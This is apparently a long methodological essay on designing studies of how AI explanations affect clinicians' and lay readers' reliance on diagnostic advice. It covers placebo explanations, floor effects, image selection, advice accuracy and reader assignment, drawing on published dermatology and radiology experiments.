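After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of the AI's text and the length of the radiologists' answers, the advantage of reasoning over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its advantage over the standard output fell from 7.2 to 2.5. They report that the advantage over no AI remained significant (p = 0.012) but give no test for the second.

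The 2.5-point figure is not a reliable estimate of the explanation effect, because adjusting for time can remove part of that effect. Checking an explanation takes time, and that checking may be how a good explanation helps. Nearly all the reasoning texts were also much longer than the standard ones, so a regression has little information to separate the effect of length from that of format. Adding an arm in which participants read equally long texts without reasons would separate them directly.

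### Placebo explanations

The idea of an empty explanation comes from a 1978 social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if they were given no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

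Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations with a simulated diet app. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanation. A second group read placebo explanations, such as that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The third group read that the app had based its calculations on the mother's details. Questionnaire scores for trust were generally higher with either kind of explanation than with none. Four of the ten people in each group that got explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

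Groups of ten are too small to establish much, and even a difference of four people against none gives a p-value of about 0.09. The real explanations also stated how certain the app was, and the four people who followed them gave that certainty as their reason. They may have been persuaded by the confidence figure rather than the rest of the explanation, so the figure needs its own arm.

A larger study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), used a placebo explanation with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients in five scenarios without AI and twelve with simulated advice, a third of which was wrong. The advice came with no explanation, a placebo, four influential features of the patient's history, or relevant rules of thumb for prescribing.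 The placebo was a statement that the recommendations were based on the patients' ICD-9 codes, which are standard diagnosis codes. An expert panel had scored each drug from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best choice).

| Support | Average score, advice right | Average score, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Advice only | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Advice with placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Advice with patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
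| Advice with rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the advice was right, none of the scores differed significantly. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw patient features scored 0.095 lower than they did without AI, a significant drop. This shows that wrong advice with an explanation is worse than no advice, but the control arms do not establish Jacobs and colleagues' conclusion that explanations can make over-reliance worse. Scores fell by 0.059 with the advice alone. The additional drop of 0.036 with patient features was not significant, and neither was the difference of 0.049 between the features and the placebo.

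The placebo in that study was also a single sentence, so it could not control for reading time. Researchers in other fields have matched length more carefully. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, a trial of a fake pain treatment, the experimenter gave one group 280 words about why the treatment suited them personally and the other group 298 words about painkillers used in hospitals.

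A placebo explanation, which has no useful content, can still affect how people respond to an AI. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) found that people changed their answers more when the AI gave an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good. But *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert) found no significant difference in trust between a placebo and no explanation among 37 adolescents using a maths website. In an image-classification experiment, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. If a placebo made the AI look broken, any real explanation would look good by comparison. The advice-with-confidence arm guards against this by showing whether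 the placebo itself raised or lowered accuracy.

For an experiment like Xu and colleagues' study of moles, a suitable placebo might have the same number of bullet points and words as the real text, but describe how software resizes a photograph and compares it with patterns from earlier photographs. It should leave out the mole's shape and colour, the AI's accuracy, and general facts about melanoma, which could teach lay readers something useful. A heat map is harder to imitate. Random patches of colour would probably look like a malfunction, so an even tint over the whole mole may be safer.

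Researchers should compare diagnoses across these arms, not only ask readers what they thought of the explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested empty and useful explanations of advice on when to claim US Social Security. Users rated the two as equally satisfying, according to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026).

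## Choosing readers and giving each group a suitable task

Lay people and doctors usually need different diagnostic tasks. A lay person asked to name rashes from a list of 445 diseases would get almost none right, and a dermatologist asked to separate obvious melanomas from obvious moles would get almost all of them right. Both scores would leave little room to measure an explanation's effect. When each group gets a suitable task, however, the people, the task and its difficulty all differ at once. Control arms isolate the effect of explanations within each group, but they cannot show why that effect differs between lay people and doctors, because experimenters cannot randomly assign medical training as they can explanations.

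This problem affects the best-known claim from the skin-diagnosis experiment, Zewe's report that clinicians, unlike non-experts, were "not tripped up" by incorrect AI assistance.

### How a low score can look like resilience

Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one. A reader who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's has fully followed the AI, but their accuracy stays the same. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were right on 11.5% of images unaided, so for almost nine images in ten, over-reliance could not be detected from their accuracy. Even if they had copied every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 11.5 points, whereas the lay readers' accuracy fell by at least 14.6 points with every kind of support.

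A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose readers adopt the AI's diagnosis on a share *s* of images, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise keep their own. If their unaided accuracy is *p*, then:

gain when the advice is right = *s* × (1 − *p*)

loss when the advice is wrong = *s* × *p*

The gain and the loss add up to *s* for any value of *p*, so their sum estimates how often readers adopt advice, regardless of their initial accuracy. Averaged over the four kinds of support, the sum was 27.7 points for lay readers. For physicians it was 27.6, calculated from the regression, so by this measure the two groups followed the AI almost equally often.

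The table shows what the model predicts if both groups adopt the AI's diagnosis 28% of the time.

| | Lay readers | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 69.7% | 11.5% |
| Predicted change, advice right | +8.5 points | +24.8 points |
| Predicted change, advice wrong | −19.5 points | −3.2 points |

The same behaviour produces a large loss of accuracy in one group and a barely visible one in the other. The model's predictions for lay readers are close to the real averages of +10.6 and −17.0. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the advice was wrong, so they may have resisted it a little more than the model predicts, but this rests on only a handful of answers. About 77 physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and each saw wrong advice on two or three images, for roughly 190 decisions in total. About 22 of those would have been right without advice, and the model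 predicts that wrong advice would make six of them wrong. That number would be smaller if the images the classifier got wrong were also harder for physicians.

The averages hide a difference between kinds of support. The physicians' sum was higher than the lay readers' with the prediction alone (34.9 points) and lower with text (22.1 points), though chance could explain the gap between the physicians' two figures.

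A better test would count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis after first entering a different one. This measure avoids a floor effect because physicians can adopt the AI's mistake even when their first diagnosis was also wrong. Researchers could also study doctors with high initial accuracy, such as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment. Wrong suggestions cut those radiologists' accuracy by almost half, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors generally resist bad advice.

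### What the medical students repair

The medical students in Xu and colleagues' study did the same task as the physicians, so the task cannot explain a difference between those two groups. But a bridging group makes two other groups comparable only if it does both of their tasks. The students never did the lay task, judging moles, so comparing them with the physicians gives no direct evidence about lay people. If they had done both tasks, the change in their behaviour would have shown the effect of the task, and the researchers could have allowed for it when comparing lay people with physicians.

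The label "deferential", for readers who were right only when the AI was, is also a problem because readers can get it without deferring to the AI. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of missing all two or three wrong-advice images and getting the label. A student who also ignores the AI and is right 8.4% of the time would have about an 80% chance. This three-point gap in skill is enough to produce the whole 6.7-point difference in deference that the study found between students and physicians.

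The same flaw affects the finding that the most deferential users were the weakest without AI. Deferential lay readers scored 65.8% unaided and the others 72.5%, and among physicians the adjusted gap was 19.4 points. To be classed as non-deferential, a reader has to reach a correct diagnosis that the AI did not supply, and skilled readers will do that more often even if everyone treats the AI alike. The comparison would therefore look much the same whether or not weaker readers are easier to mislead.

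### Giving both groups the same task

The most direct remedy is to give both groups the same task. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) did this with seven therapists and ten students who had no experience of stroke rehabilitation. After a tutorial, everyone watched videos of stroke survivors raising a cup to the mouth and scored the quality of the movement, first without help and then with an AI's score. One version of the system displayed the three measurements that most affected the AI's score. The other added counterfactual explanations, which state how the measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score.

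In each version the AI was right on three videos and wrong on five. Wrong advice lowered the therapists' F1 score, an accuracy measure that drops with both missed cases and false alarms, by 8.6 points with the measurements alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. The lay participants' scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points. Because everyone did the same task, this comparison is better evidence than the contrast between moles and rashes that expertise protects against wrong advice. However, it comes from only 17 people, and the groups differed in more than clinical training, since the lay participants were all university students and reported more experience with recent technology.

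Counterfactuals may also have made the therapists more sceptical without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Compared with the measurements alone, counterfactuals reduced therapists' agreement with wrong advice by 11 decisions out of 35 and with right advice by 6 out of 21, nearly the same proportion. General distrust is enough to improve accuracy when an AI is wrong in five cases out of eight. Lay participants were much more selective, with reductions of 28 out of 50 for wrong advice and 4 out of 30 for right advice.

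Later work casts doubt on whether counterfactuals generally reduce reliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw counterfactuals that gave ranges of values relied on the AI more than people who saw no explanation. This effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key features, and counterfactuals that gave single values had no significant effect. *Show Me How* (2025) adds that knowledge of AI can matter as well as knowledge of the subject. Novices seemed inclined to over-rely on a chatbot's counterfactuals, while users who knew about language models' faults were more cautious. However, the researchers did not measure over-reliance directly.

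Doctors from different specialties can share a task more easily. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians in the second group often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so than radiologists. Each doctor saw eight cases with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Half the cases included arrows pointing to the area on which the diagnosis was based. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

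Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). As with the skin-tone gaps, showing that arrows help non-specialists more requires a direct test of the difference, which the published model did not include. The difference is 2.3 points, and a rough calculation from the two p-values gives it a p-value of about 0.5.

The radiologists were also close to a ceiling, reaching 94.6% accuracy with arrows and advice labelled as AI. Near a ceiling, the conclusion can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or odds. A rise from 81% to 87% is twice as large in percentage points as a rise from 91% to 94%, yet both multiply the odds of a right answer by about 1.6. On the hardest X-ray, where the radiologists had room to improve, the arrows seemed to help them considerably.

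The advice in this experiment was always right, so the researchers scored agreement as accuracy. A doctor who agreed with all the advice without reading it would have scored 100%. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether the arrows helped doctors see the abnormality or just made them more likely to agree. Gaube and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment with the same cases, which included wrong advice, physicians often failed to reject it.

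Their analysis was more careful than many because it included random effects for both readers and cases. It treated the doctors and the X-rays as samples and estimated how much each varied. Only six of the eight cases entered the analysis, because one X-ray was normal and had no abnormality to mark, and a technical fault left another without its arrows. In the model, a non-radiologist with unannotated advice from a supposed human had about an 85% chance of being right on a typical case. That chance falls to 67% if the case is one standard deviation harder, and to 73% if the doctor is one standard deviation weaker. The choice of X-ray thus mattered more than the choice of doctor, although the study had only six X-rays and over 200 doctors.

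### Matching groups on unaided accuracy

When the two groups cannot do the same task, researchers can give each group a different task, chosen so that both score about the same without AI help. Both groups' scores then have similar room to rise and fall, so different starting scores cannot explain a larger loss in one group. The images and explanations may still differ between the tasks, however, and this could account for a difference in results.

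Doctors can start with accuracy well above chance on dermatology tasks. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which physicians sorted skin lesions into nine categories and were right 65.9% of the time on average. That is close to the 69.7% that Xu and colleagues' lay readers achieved on moles, but guessing is right half the time with two options and only a ninth of the time with nine. If readers either know the answer or guess evenly among the options, the lay readers knew it on about 39% of images and the physicians on about 62%. Matching the difficulty of the two groups' tasks therefore requires the same number of options as well as the same score.

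It also helps to know how each group compares with the AI. According to the abstract published by the Institut national du cancer (2026), the best model in the same study reached 72.2%. It did better than readers with under three years' experience, matched those with three to ten years, and fell short of those with more than ten, who reached 74.2%. A novice would therefore be sensible to follow this model more often than a veteran does. Greater reliance among less experienced readers is a sign of gullibility only if they also follow advice they had good reason to reject.

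### Recruiting readers and checking the data

Researchers can easily find lay readers through paid research websites, but doctors are scarce, so studies often recruit them from several sources. Xu and colleagues used two hospital networks and four online platforms, and Gaube and colleagues emailed hospitals and residency programmes across the US and Canada. Each source attracts somewhat different people, so researchers should record where every reader came from and check that the study arms contain a similar mix.

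They should also verify that people recruited as doctors are doctors, using a licence number or a hospital email address. Xu and colleagues' statistical models for physicians include an age category of "Under 18", which no primary care physician can belong to, so at least one participant must have entered the wrong age or not been a physician. With about 19 physicians in each condition, a few such people could noticeably change a result.

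A short set of unaided images at the start measures readers' skill much better than asking them how much they know. Physicians who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease were 13.7 points more confident than the others (p < 0.001), but only 4.3 points more accurate, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.265). Lay people with experience of skin disease were 6.7 points more confident than those without it, but no more accurate. Researchers can also use the scores from the unaided images to check whether an explanation works differently for stronger and weaker readers within each group.

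Lay readers need a tutorial and some practice, or the experiment will mostly measure confusion about the task. But a tutorial can favour one kind of explanation. In Xu and colleagues' study, the tutorial taught lay readers the ABCDE rule, and the text explanations then followed it. This may have made text more persuasive than heat maps or similar images, which did not use the rule. Such a tutorial also makes readers less like members of the public, who use a chatbot without that preparation. Researchers could test the tutorial's effect by giving a random half of the readers one that covers only how to use the software.

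The tutorial also has to tell readers about the AI. *Show Me How* recommends telling non-experts about the known faults of language models. Such a warning will change how much readers rely on the AI, so every arm should get the same one, and it should resemble whatever warning the real product would carry.

Attention checks identify people who click through without reading. Xu and colleagues placed one in the middle of the session. A good check is a task unrelated to the diagnosis, such as selecting a named option. Using an image with absurd AI advice would remove the readers who over-rely the most, whose behavior is part of what the study is meant to measure.

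Time limits are harder to set because explanations take time to read. Xu and colleagues removed participants who averaged under ten seconds or over five minutes per image. Limits like these exclude people who obviously clicked through or abandoned the session. But Lee and Chew's participants spent 75 seconds on a decision with counterfactuals and 57 without, so a cut-off based on total time can remove more people from one arm than from another, making the arms less comparable. Basing the limit on practice items or on the unaided first diagnosis avoids this, because participants have not yet seen an explanation.

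Pay also affects how carefully people read. Lee and Chew paid everyone a fixed amount, and Gaube and colleagues entered doctors in a raffle. Under either scheme, a reader who quickly copies the AI can expect the same reward as one who thinks. A bonus for correct diagnoses gives readers a reason to catch the AI's mistakes. If readers answer both before and after seeing the advice, the bonus should depend on one answer chosen at random, because rewarding only the final answer would encourage them to neglect the first. Researchers should pay the bonus at the end, since paying it after each image would reveal how often the AI is right. A small bonus may matter little to doctors, so a difference between them and lay readers could partly reflect how much each group valued the money.

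All these rules leave room for choice, and a researcher who has seen the results can usually find a reasonable-sounding exclusion that improves them. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the exclusions before collecting data, reporting how many readers each rule removed from each arm, and repeating the analysis with those readers included. Gaube and colleagues registered their study in advance. They also asked participants in their earlier experiment not to take part again, but could not enforce this because the data were anonymous. A coded identifier stored separately from the answers would have let them enforce it.

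### Why lay volunteers are poor stand-ins for clinicians

An explanation can expose an AI's error only to someone able to recognise the error. This limits what a test on lay volunteers can show about a clinical tool, even though they cost less and are quicker to recruit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) gave online volunteers explanations of an AI's route through a maze. Over-reliance fell when the explanation highlighted where the route crossed a wall, and people did not over-rely once they knew that the AI was wrong. Unlike spotting a line that crosses a wall, seeing that a supposedly irregular border is normal for a harmless mole takes training. An explanation that points to the border may therefore expose an error to a dermatologist but hide it from a volunteer.

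Prior knowledge can change how explanations affect trust, even among lay people. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) tested explanations from apps that suggest diagnoses for symptoms, and concluded that they have little effect on trust when people already know the disease. Clinicians know most of the diseases they are asked about, so explanations may have little effect on their trust too.

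Clinicians also bring habits from work that lay volunteers lack. In the study of nine lesion categories, clinicians accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Volunteers have never been responsible for a missed melanoma, so they may weigh the two errors quite differently even with the same overall accuracy. Lay volunteers are the right readers for a product meant for the public. For a clinical product, they can show whether the instructions make sense and the software works, but only testing with clinicians can show how the explanations affect clinical decisions.

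## Choosing the images and setting how often the AI is wrong

The choice of images can influence a result more than the choice of readers. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read them but were not specialist radiologists. In their statistical model, the variance in difficulty between X-rays was five times the variance in skill between readers. The images also determine how often the AI's advice is wrong, and this can change which kind of support looks best.

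### Establishing the right diagnosis

Researchers score each answer against a *reference diagnosis*, which they treat as correct. For a suspected skin cancer, the best reference is a biopsy, because a pathologist can see evidence in the tissue that isn't in the photograph. Doctors usually diagnose rashes without a biopsy, from an examination and the patient's history, so a study of rashes often has to rely on a panel of experts for the reference diagnosis.

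Groh and colleagues collected photographs of rashes from textbooks, online atlases and search engines, and three dermatologists checked that each diagnosis fitted the visible signs. The panel had only the photographs, as the readers did, so it could have made the same mistakes. One way to check the reference diagnoses is to see whether any expert reader reaches them independently. At least one dermatologist in the experiment did so for 77% of the images. This rose to 98% after a correct suggestion from the AI, but that is weaker evidence because the suggestion may have persuaded them.

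In Kayser and colleagues' study, three radiologists judged whether the disease the AI suggested was absent, possibly present or definitely present, and the majority view decided whether the advice counted as right. The radiologists agreed only moderately, even after the researchers had dropped every case that one radiologist called definite and another called absent. Kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.45 and 0.50 for each pair. Dropping such cases makes the reference more reliable, but it also removes some of the doubtful cases on which a doctor would most want help. The radiologists could also see the AI's suggestion while they judged the X-ray, so it may have swayed them as it sways readers. A panel should record its own diagnoses before it sees the AI's suggestion.

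### Selecting and balancing the images

Readers need images that are clear enough to diagnose. Xu and colleagues used only photographs larger than 400 by 400 pixels, and one of the dermatologists working with Groh and colleagues removed 66 images because of low resolution or a doubtful diagnosis. Both teams also avoided images they had used to train their classifiers, because the AI would probably have done unusually well on them.

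Difficult images should stay in the study if the reference diagnosis is sound. When Groh and colleagues' dermatologists reviewed the results, the images readers diagnosed best showed classic signs of the disease, and those they diagnosed worst looked atypical. Xu and colleagues' AI also did poorly on atypical cases. Removing such images would make both readers and AI look better and discard many of the natural errors the study needs.

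The next step is to divide the *image pool*, the full set from which the software draws each reader's images, into strata such as "melanoma on dark skin". Xu and colleagues' lay pool had 82 images, half of them melanomas and half nevi, with light and dark skin equally common. They defined light and dark by the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. Only 13% of their expert-labelled photographs showed the two darkest types, so a random draw of 12 would have included fewer than two such photographs on average. Some strata can be hard to fill. Groh and colleagues found too few pictures of Lyme disease on dark skin and of secondary syphilis on light skin, so a dermatologist added 11 images from their own teaching materials.

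Researchers should publish a list of the images that includes the disease, skin tone and AI advice for each. Without this list, even the number of images in the pool can be unclear. Xu and colleagues' preprint reports 182 images in the physicians' pool, but its counts for the separate diseases add up to 282.

Balancing the strata also changes *prevalence*, the share of cases with a given disease. Groh and colleagues cite survey data in which 2.69% of people had atopic dermatitis and fewer than 0.01% had cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, but their experiment used 31 images of the dermatitis and 48 of the lymphoma. A realistic mix would have left almost no lymphomas to study. However, an artificial mix affects any average across diseases. Xu and colleagues' lay readers improved by 11.1 points on nevi and 0.5 on melanomas, which averages about 6 points when the two are equally common. If one case in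 ten were a melanoma, the average would be about 10 points. Studies should therefore report results for each disease separately.

### How many errors each reader sees

Xu and colleagues gave every lay reader exactly ten right predictions and two wrong ones. If the software had instead drawn 12 images at random, each with an 83.3% chance of a right prediction, about 11% of readers would have seen no wrong predictions. Others would have seen four or five and might have stopped following the AI's advice. Fixing the number prevents this variation between readers from affecting the comparison between explanations.

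If a reader sees only two cases with wrong advice, their accuracy on those cases can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor measure of that reader. Kayser and colleagues set the advice accuracy at 70%, a compromise meant to produce enough errors without making the AI look too unreliable. They showed each reader 20 X-rays with each kind of support, about six of them with wrong advice. This gave them roughly 510 decisions on wrong advice for each kind of support, compared with about 156 for text in the human-first half of Xu and colleagues' lay study.

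An AI can mistake a melanoma for a nevus, which gives false reassurance, or a nevus for a melanoma, which raises a false alarm. If most of the wrong advice in a study is of one type, researchers can't separate readers' response to wrong advice from their response to that disease. If each reader sees two errors, a sensible plan is to show one of each type and vary the skin tones across readers so that every combination of error type and skin tone occurs equally often.

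### How advice accuracy can change the winner

The average effect of AI support depends on the advice accuracy, *a*:

average change = *a* × (gain when advice is right) − (1 − *a*) × (loss when advice is wrong)

For the lay readers, *a* was 10/12, or 0.833, so the sums are:

text: 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7 points

bare prediction: 0.833 × 8.6 − 0.167 × 14.6 ≈ 4.7 points

These match the averages that Xu and colleagues report, apart from a 0.1 rounding difference for the bare prediction. Other values of *a* can be used to estimate what would have happened with a better or worse AI.

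| Advice accuracy | Text | Bare prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 83.3% (the experiment) | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

Compared with the prediction alone, text added 4.8 points to the gain from right advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. Text therefore gives the better overall result only when the advice is right more than 57.5% of the time, which is the value of *a* at which 4.8 × *a* = 6.5 × (1 − *a*).

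When the AI's advice is right 57.5% of the time, however, both text and the bare prediction would leave readers less accurate than they were on their own. Text starts to help when the advice is about 61% accurate, and the bare prediction at about 63%. On these estimates, readers are more accurate on average with text than with the bare prediction whenever the AI is accurate enough to help. That doesn't make text safer, because the average gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm the same weight.

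The crossover point is also uncertain. Each lay reader saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the extra loss of 6.5 points is a rough estimate. If the extra gain stayed the same, the crossover would fall to about 45% with a true extra loss of 4 points and rise to about 65% with a loss of 9 points.

### Why readers may respond differently to a worse AI

All these figures assume that the gains and losses stay the same as the accuracy of the advice changes. Groh and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would not. The researchers made the stronger version of their AI by correcting a random 65% of the weaker version's mistakes. They randomly assigned each physician to one version and said only that the AI was not perfectly accurate.

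The two versions made identical predictions on 236 of the 364 images. On those images, primary care physicians added the AI's suggestion to their diagnoses 54% of the time with the weaker version and 61% with the stronger one. For dermatologists, the figures were 40% and 47%. Both differences are significant. Since the suggestions were the same, the physicians must have been reacting to how the AI had performed on other images. This was easy to judge because the software showed the reference diagnosis after each case. Readers who get no feedback would have to notice errors themselves, so their reliance on the AI might change less.

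The gains in accuracy changed too. On the eight main diseases, the weaker version was right about 57% of the time and raised the accuracy of physicians' first diagnoses by about 8 points, while wrong suggestions lowered it by only 1.2 points. If correct suggestions had helped equally with both versions, the stronger version, which was right about 83% of the time, should have raised accuracy by about 12 points. The researchers' regression estimates the gain at about 16 points. This rough comparison suggests that reweighting can underestimate the benefit of a better AI. By the same reasoning, reweighting may overestimate how often readers would follow a worse one.

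A worse classifier would also make mistakes on easier images, which readers are more likely to have diagnosed correctly by themselves. The AI could then lead them to change more correct answers, but they would also be more likely to notice that it is wrong. The calculation cannot show which effect is larger. A team that wants to know how an explanation performs at 60% accuracy and at 90% should randomly assign readers to the two levels.

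### Real errors and planned errors

Xu et al. and Kayser et al. kept their models' real mistakes and selected images so that the mistakes occurred at a fixed rate. Readers in such a study see wrong advice that a real model gave, on the kind of image it tends to get wrong. But these images are likely to be harder or stranger than the images with correct advice. Readers might do badly on them even without AI, so studies need to report unaided scores separately for each set.

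Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing the errors themselves. They can then give some readers right advice and others wrong advice on the same image. Planned errors have to be plausible. When Groh and colleagues' classifier predicted only "other", the software suggested one of 36 less common diseases at random. A doctor can easily dismiss a random disease, which may partly explain why physicians replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases with wrong advice. They were easier to sway when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong. Dermatologists then put the AI's wrong suggestion first in 10% of their answers, and primary care physicians did so in 14%.

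In a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Jabbour and colleagues also planned the faulty reasoning behind the AI's errors. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that each clinician diagnosed two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

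Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes one of the biases. The model tended to predict heart failure in overweight patients, and its explanation highlighted body fat on the X-ray. Michigan Engineering quotes Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, as saying that an explanation might help here because clinicians who saw the faulty reasoning could discount the prediction.

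The explanations mostly did not help clinicians catch the AI's errors. Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Biased predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each clinician saw only three biased cases. A heat map that highlights body fat is about as clear a warning as a heat map can give, so this is good evidence that clinicians do not reliably use such maps to catch errors. The trial ended in January 2023, before language-model explanations were common, and it does not show how often real products have faults of this kind.

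### Rating the explanations

An explanation can be good or bad whether the advice is right or wrong, so researchers need to rate the two separately. The raters should be experts who don't take part in the experiment as readers. In Kayser and colleagues' study, three radiologists scored each explanation from one to seven for factual correctness. They scored how correctly it supported the advice when the advice was right, and how correctly it pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested disease when the advice was wrong. An explanation of wrong advice could score well by accurately describing a cloudy patch in the lung but attributing it to the wrong disease. The scores do not measure whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning.

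Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations at the median score and gave each combination a name.

| | Explanation more correct | Explanation less correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **Advice wrong** | Misleading | Revealing |

Every reader saw advice alone, with a heat map, with text and with both, in random order. The text came from a model that the researchers had trained on hospital radiology reports. Averaged over all the X-rays, the four kinds of support did not differ significantly. When the advice was wrong, readers were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Misleading text made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice than no explanation did.

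By contrast, when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, readers were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, because flaws in the text did less to put them off following the advice. Xu and colleagues' lay readers also gained more from poor text than from poor heat maps when the advice was right. In both studies, text seems to have increased agreement with the AI without helping readers judge when to agree. On average, Kayser and colleagues' readers also believed that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were right 70% of the time.

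Text and heat maps together worked best when the explanation's quality matched the advice, meaning it was more correct for right advice and less correct for wrong advice. On those X-rays, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with advice alone. This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though some of the study's other results did not. The benefit also depends on how the cases were sampled. The researchers chose them to spread the quality scores as evenly as possible, so the share of matching explanations may differ from what a real system would produce.

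The cut-off between good and bad explanations also affects what a comparison means. A median split labels half of the explanations as worse even if all of them are good. Xu and colleagues' fixed cut-off of three out of five has a clearer meaning but can leave very few images in some groups. Agreement among their three dermatologists, measured by kappa, was only 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, so a different panel would probably have classified many explanations differently.

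Neither method assigns explanation quality at random. Models may well produce their worst explanations for the hardest images, and an image with a poor heat map may have an excellent text explanation. Comparing poor text with poor heat maps can therefore mean comparing different images. Kayser and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for differences in difficulty between X-rays, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

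### Giving correct advice a wrong explanation

Researchers can test explanation quality directly by keeping the image and advice fixed and changing only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this method outside imaging. Physicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the same dose and a faulty explanation. A genuine explanation listed patient features and how much each contributed to the recommendation. The researchers made the faulty ones by shuffling the contributions among the features, and experts checked that none happened to describe a plausible but rare case. The physicians did not know the explanations were faulty.

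This design keeps the advice constant, but the faulty explanation always comes last, after the physician has already considered the case twice. Randomly assigning some physicians to the genuine explanation at that stage would provide a fair comparison. The researchers also combined dose accuracy and confidence into one score. It would be better to keep them separate, because a false explanation that only made a physician more confident in a good dose could look beneficial. Shuffled contributions may also be easier to spot than a language model's errors, which tend to sound reasonable.

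In a study of moles, two groups could see the same correct diagnosis of melanoma, one with an accurate description of the mole and the other with a description that calls its smooth border irregular. If both groups followed the advice equally often, readers would seem to be paying little attention to whether the description was true. If the second group followed it less often, their accuracy would be lower, even though it is sensible to doubt an AI that gives false reasons. Researchers should therefore decide in advance whether they are testing readers' accuracy or their ability to notice a bad explanation. They should also tell lay readers afterwards which descriptions were false, so that nobody is left with the wrong idea of what a melanoma looks like.

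## Ordering the decisions and assigning readers to conditions

After choosing its readers and images, a team still has to decide whether each reader gets one kind of support or several, and whether the advice appears before or after the reader's own diagnosis.

### One condition per reader, or several

In a *between-reader* design, each reader gets one condition. Xu and colleagues used eight groups, one for each combination of four kinds of support and two orders. In a *within-reader* design, each reader gets several conditions. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, each reader used all four kinds of support. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the same 76 dermatologists with and without explanations.

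| | One condition per reader | Several conditions per reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Readers** | More, because groups can differ in skill by chance | Fewer, because each reader is compared with themselves |
| **Learning** | Practice helps every condition about equally | Practice helps whichever condition comes later |
| **Fatigue** | Sessions can be short | Sessions are longer, or each condition gets fewer images |
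| **Carry-over** | None between conditions | One kind of support can change how readers use the next |

Within-reader and between-reader designs produce the same number of decisions if each reader judges the same number of images. If 80 physicians judge 12 images each, each of four kinds of support gets 240 decisions under either design. A session that short is also hard to divide among four kinds of support. Xu and colleagues' lay readers each saw only two pieces of wrong advice, too few to cover all four. Kayser and colleagues solved this by asking each reader to judge 80 X-rays, which takes far more of a doctor's time.

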